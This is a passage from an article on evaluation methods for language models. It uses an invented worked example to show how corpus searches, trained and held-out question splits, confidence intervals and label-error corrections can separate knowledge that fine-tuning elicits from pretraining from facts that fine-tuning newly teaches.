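| Sun and Dredze | None of their own | Each checkpoint, with solved examples | Test sets |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chosen pretraining mix | Mathematics problems | New problems |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Document counts for names | Ten questions per name | Facts in the training pages |

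Exact counts would be most useful for the facts that Gekhman and colleagues had to call unknown. With a public corpus, researchers could divide these into facts that the corpus states and facts that a thorough search doesn't find. They could then fine-tune the model on other facts and compare its accuracy on the two groups. If accuracy improved only for the facts found in the corpus, this would be strong evidence that fine-tuning had elicited knowledge from pretraining, provided the questions in both groups were equally easy to guess.

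## A verification worked through with numbers

An invented example can show how a corpus search, a test of the base model and fine-tuning fit together. A researcher has a fully released model and 400 factual questions, one of which asks where Dante was born. All the results are made up, though some resemble those of real experiments. The researcher searches the text from every stage of the model's training, checks the hits, and sorts the questions into four groups:

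| Group | What the search found | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 10 or more documents that state the fact | 150 |
| Thinly supported | 1 to 9 documents that state the fact | 90 |
| Terms only | Documents that name the subject and the answer but don't state the fact | 100 |
| No match | No document that names both | 60 |

The terms-only questions need their own group because some of the documents may imply the fact without stating it.

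The researcher then randomly splits each group into a trained half and a held-out half. The fine-tuning data contains the questions and answers from the trained half and nothing from the held-out half. The model answers all the questions closed-book before and after fine-tuning.

This split separates elicitation from new learning because the answer to one question can't teach a model an unrelated fact. A training example that gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw contains no information about Dante's. If Dante is in the held-out half and the model can name Florence as his birthplace only after fine-tuning, it must have learned this in pretraining or guessed. The fine-tuning data does contain the answers for the trained half, so it is the most likely source of a fact there if the search found nothing about that fact and the base model couldn't give it.

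### How many questions are enough?

Half of the no-match group is only 30 questions. Each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the researcher could not observe an accuracy of 2 or 3 percent at all. Suppose the fine-tuned model gets one of the 30 right. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, with *p* as the share correct and *n* as the number of questions, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

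This gives a range from −3.1 to 9.8 percent, although accuracy can't be negative. If the model got none right, the range would shrink to exactly zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

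(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For one correct answer in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6 to 16.7 percent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes several alternatives to the usual formula as reasonable, and the choice makes little difference here, since the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.1 to 17.2 percent. With any of these methods, 30 questions can't distinguish a model that knows almost none of the no-match facts from one that knows a sixth of them.

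The researcher therefore needs a larger group. Since 60 of the first 400 questions had no match, finding 200 without a match would take about 1,330 questions. The researcher picks 200 of these at random for each of the four groups, 800 in all. Each half of each group now has 100 questions, and three correct answers out of 100 give an interval of 1.0 to 8.5 percent.

### Results for the two halves

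The trained and held-out halves of each group had the same accuracy before fine-tuning. These are the invented results:

| Group | Held-out, before | Held-out, after | Held-out answers that became right | Held-out answers that became wrong | Trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 30% | 52% | 27 | 5 | 95% |
| Thinly supported | 12% | 19% | 11 | 4 | 88% |
| Terms only | 4% | 6% | 4 | 2 | 82% |
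| No match | 2% | 3% | 2 | 1 | 80% |

In the well-supported group, accuracy on held-out questions rose by 22 points. The model answered the same questions both times, so the researcher can compare the answers question by question. Bowyer and colleagues explain that this usually gives a more precise estimate, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. A simple Bayesian calculation puts the gain between about 11 and 32 points. Treating the two tests as unrelated would widen the range to about 9 to 35 points.

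The no-match group gained one point, which is one question and could easily be chance. Fine-tuning therefore improved held-out answers where the corpus states the fact many times, but had no detectable effect where the search found nothing. This difference is good evidence of elicitation. The thinly supported group gained 7 points, but the range is about −1 to 14, so that result is inconclusive.

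Accuracy on the trained half of the no-match group rose from 2 to 80 percent. Accuracy on the held-out half rose by one point, so about 77 of the 78 points came from training on the answers. That gain is new learning if the group's labels are correct. Accuracy below 100 percent is normal, since Xue and colleagues also found that models fail to learn some of their fine-tuning examples.

The trained half of the well-supported group is harder to interpret. It gained 65 points, of which about 22 would probably have come without training on those answers. The other 43 could be new learning, or the training could have strengthened facts that the model had stored only weakly. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* found that after 20 passes over the fine-tuning data, its model had learned 98.4 percent of the terms it had answered correctly at least once in 50 samples beforehand, compared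 with 69.7 percent of the others. The terms it had answered correctly took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, and the others took 11.4. A fact that a model learns in the first pass or two is therefore more likely to have been partly known already, but speed alone can't show where a particular answer came from.

If Dante's birthplace is in the trained half and the model's answer goes from wrong to right, the researcher can't tell whether fine-tuning elicited the fact or taught it. A researcher testing for a particular fact should therefore keep it, and anything that implies it, out of the fine-tuning data.

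### Testing the labels

Some of the no-match facts may be in the corpus in a form that the search missed. The model's answers give a rough estimate of how many. Suppose that the fine-tuned model answers these mislabelled questions as well as it answers the held-out well-supported ones, with 52 percent accuracy, and gets none of the other no-match questions right. The share of mislabelled questions is then

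3 ÷ 52 ≈ 6 percent

Any lucky guesses would reduce this share, because they would leave fewer correct answers to explain. If *a* is the accuracy in the no-match group, *s* the accuracy on mislabelled questions and *g* the rate of correct guesses on the rest, then

share mislabelled = (a − g) ÷ (s − g)

With a guessing rate of 2 percent, this gives (3 − 2) ÷ (52 − 2) = 2 percent. The formula is a form of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects a measured rate for the errors of the test that produced it. Here the test is whether the model can answer the question. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same estimator in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to correct scores given by a language model.

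The 6 percent estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three correct answers. If no answers are guesses, the interval from Lee and colleagues, which also allows for uncertainty in the 52 percent, runs from about 1 to 17 percent. The first design had only 30 held-out questions. Even the simpler calculation, which treats the 52 percent as exact, gives that design an upper limit of 16.7 ÷ 52 ≈ 32 percent, so it could not have ruled out that almost a third of the group was mislabelled.

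The assumption about mislabelled questions matters just as much. A search is more likely to miss a fact that appears once in unusual wording than one that appears on 50 pages, so mislabelled questions may behave more like the thinly supported group, with 19 percent accuracy. The estimate would then be 3 ÷ 19 ≈ 16 percent, or 8.5 ÷ 19 ≈ 45 percent using the top of the Wilson interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this kind of correction becomes unstable when the test barely separates the two kinds of item, because the denominator is then small. If the model never learned the facts that the search missed, its answers can't reveal the errors, so the researcher still needs to measure the search's recall directly.

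The same calculation can be applied to the nanochat model that Gu and colleagues tested. It correctly answered 0.8 percent of unsupported Natural Questions and 19.6 percent of supported ones, which suggests that about 4 percent of the unsupported questions were mislabelled. For SQuAD, it correctly answered 1.5 and 11.4 percent, which suggests that about 13 percent were mislabelled. Both estimates are too low if the facts the search missed were rarer than the average supported fact.

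The no-match group contains only three correct answers, so the researcher can read them all and search for those facts again, using other wordings and languages. A random sample of the group's wrongly answered questions needs an equally thorough search. Otherwise the researcher would remove only correctly answered questions from the group, and the group's accuracy would fall towards zero whatever the corpus contained.

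The scoring needs checking too. If a language model judges the answers and accepts 3 percent of wrong ones, a model that knows none of the facts will score 3 percent.

### Other explanations for the gain

Some answers are easy to guess. In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, so many employers were based in New York that always answering "New York" scored fairly well when the question was where someone worked. Fine-tuning can teach a model this kind of habit, and could also teach it to guess a birthplace from the language of a person's name. The researcher can calculate the score from always giving the most common training answer for each type of question, then repeat the analysis on held-out questions whose answers never appear in the fine-tuning data. Questions that offer a choice between two names are best left out, since the model may pick the one that appears more often in its training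 data.

The no-match group also helps detect guessing, but only if it contains the same types of question with equally guessable answers. A model that has learned to guess better should then become more accurate on both groups. As another check, Gekhman and colleagues kept seven types of question out of the fine-tuning data. In their fitted formula, learning a full set of known examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the types used in fine-tuning but by only 3.2 points on the held-out types. Some of the benefit therefore seems specific to the type of question.

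The groups may also differ in difficulty, because well-supported facts tend to concern famous people and places. To check this, the researcher can match questions across groups by type, answer length and clarity, then give the model a passage containing the answer to each question. When the larger nanochat models were given the original SQuAD passages, the gap between supported and unsupported questions was 10 to 13 points. If the invented example showed a similar gap with passages, difficulty could explain only a small part of the 49-point gap without passages (52 versus 3 percent).

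Learning to give short answers could account for much of the 22-point gain. Including a few solved examples in the prompt before and after fine-tuning can help control for this. A stronger check is to fine-tune another copy of the model on questions whose answers are in the prompt, which teaches the format but not the facts. If this copy scored 45 percent on the held-out well-supported questions, only 7 of the 22 points would need another explanation. The knowledge would still have come from pretraining, but the base model's first score would have understated how well it could recall that knowledge.

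The form of the question also matters for the trained facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that what a model learns from earlier forms of request affects how it retrieves new facts. The researcher should therefore test each fact with several wordings before concluding that the model failed to learn it.

Related facts have to stay in the same half. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a person's employer determined the city where the person worked, so training on one fact could help with the other. They avoided this by splitting the data by person. When a fact connects two people, both people need to be in the same half so that the fact stays with its reverse, as with the name of Tom Cruise's mother and the name of her son.

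Keeping related questions together makes the result less precise than the number of questions suggests. If the 100 held-out questions in a group concern 25 people, with four questions each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as

100 ÷ (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 40

independent questions. The intervals would then need to be wider. It is simpler to use only one question per person.

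The no-match facts in the fine-tuning data may also have reduced the held-out gain, since learning unknown facts can lower accuracy on other questions. A second run without them would measure any reduction.

In the invented example, the model also lost five of the 30 well-supported answers it had originally got right. Losses can be much larger. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, 24 of 43 initially correct answers became wrong at least once during fine-tuning. That risk was about 90 percent lower for facts in the training data.

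That paper also counted a withheld fact as learned if the model got it right after any of the 20 passes, which gave the model 20 chances to guess correctly by luck. The researcher should choose the number of passes with a separate set of questions and use the held-out half only for the final test. In a later experiment with the same kind of split, Allen-Zhu and Li reported the result from the best of several fine-tuning settings. That suited their aim of finding the most knowledge a model could produce, but it would overstate the typical gain.

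### What to report

Someone who wants to check or repeat the experiment needs to know:

- the exact base model, which stages of its training text the search covered, and any text it left out
- the queries, languages, search tool and limits on results, with the measured precision and recall
- the rules for the four groups, fixed before fine-tuning, and the number of questions in each
- how the researcher split the questions and kept related facts together
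- the prompts, the number of attempts per question and the scoring method, with its error rates
- the fine-tuning data, the number of passes and how the researcher chose when to stop
- for each half of each group, how many answers became right and how many became wrong, with intervals
- the estimated share of mislabelled questions, its range, and the accuracy assumed for them
- the results of every control, including those that weaken the conclusion.

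Each fact also needs one of three labels:

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
| A checked document states the fact, and the training records show that the model was trained on that passage | "Stated and read" |
| All the planned searches ran in full, and none found a document that states or implies the fact | "Not found by this search" |
| The documents only imply the fact, the judges disagree, or the training records don't show whether the model was trained on the passage | "Undecided" |

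"Read" means that the passage was in the training data the model processed, not that the model learned the fact. Terms-only questions stay undecided until someone has checked enough of the hits to rule out passages that imply the answer.

The labels and test results together determine what the researcher can say about the gains. For the invented example, if the checks on labels and guessing hold up, the claims would be:

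| Facts | Change in accuracy | Justified claim |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported, read, held out | 30% to 52% | "Fine-tuning elicited some facts that the model had learned in pretraining." |
| Well supported, read, trained | 30% to 95% | "Elicitation probably accounts for about a third of the gain. The source of the rest is undecided." |
| Thinly supported, read, held out | 12% to 19% | "Whether fine-tuning elicited any of these facts is undecided." |
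| Not found by this search, held out | 2% to 3% | "We found no clear evidence of a gain." |
| Not found by this search, trained | 2% to 80% | "The model learned most of these facts from the fine-tuning data, unless the search missed many of them." |
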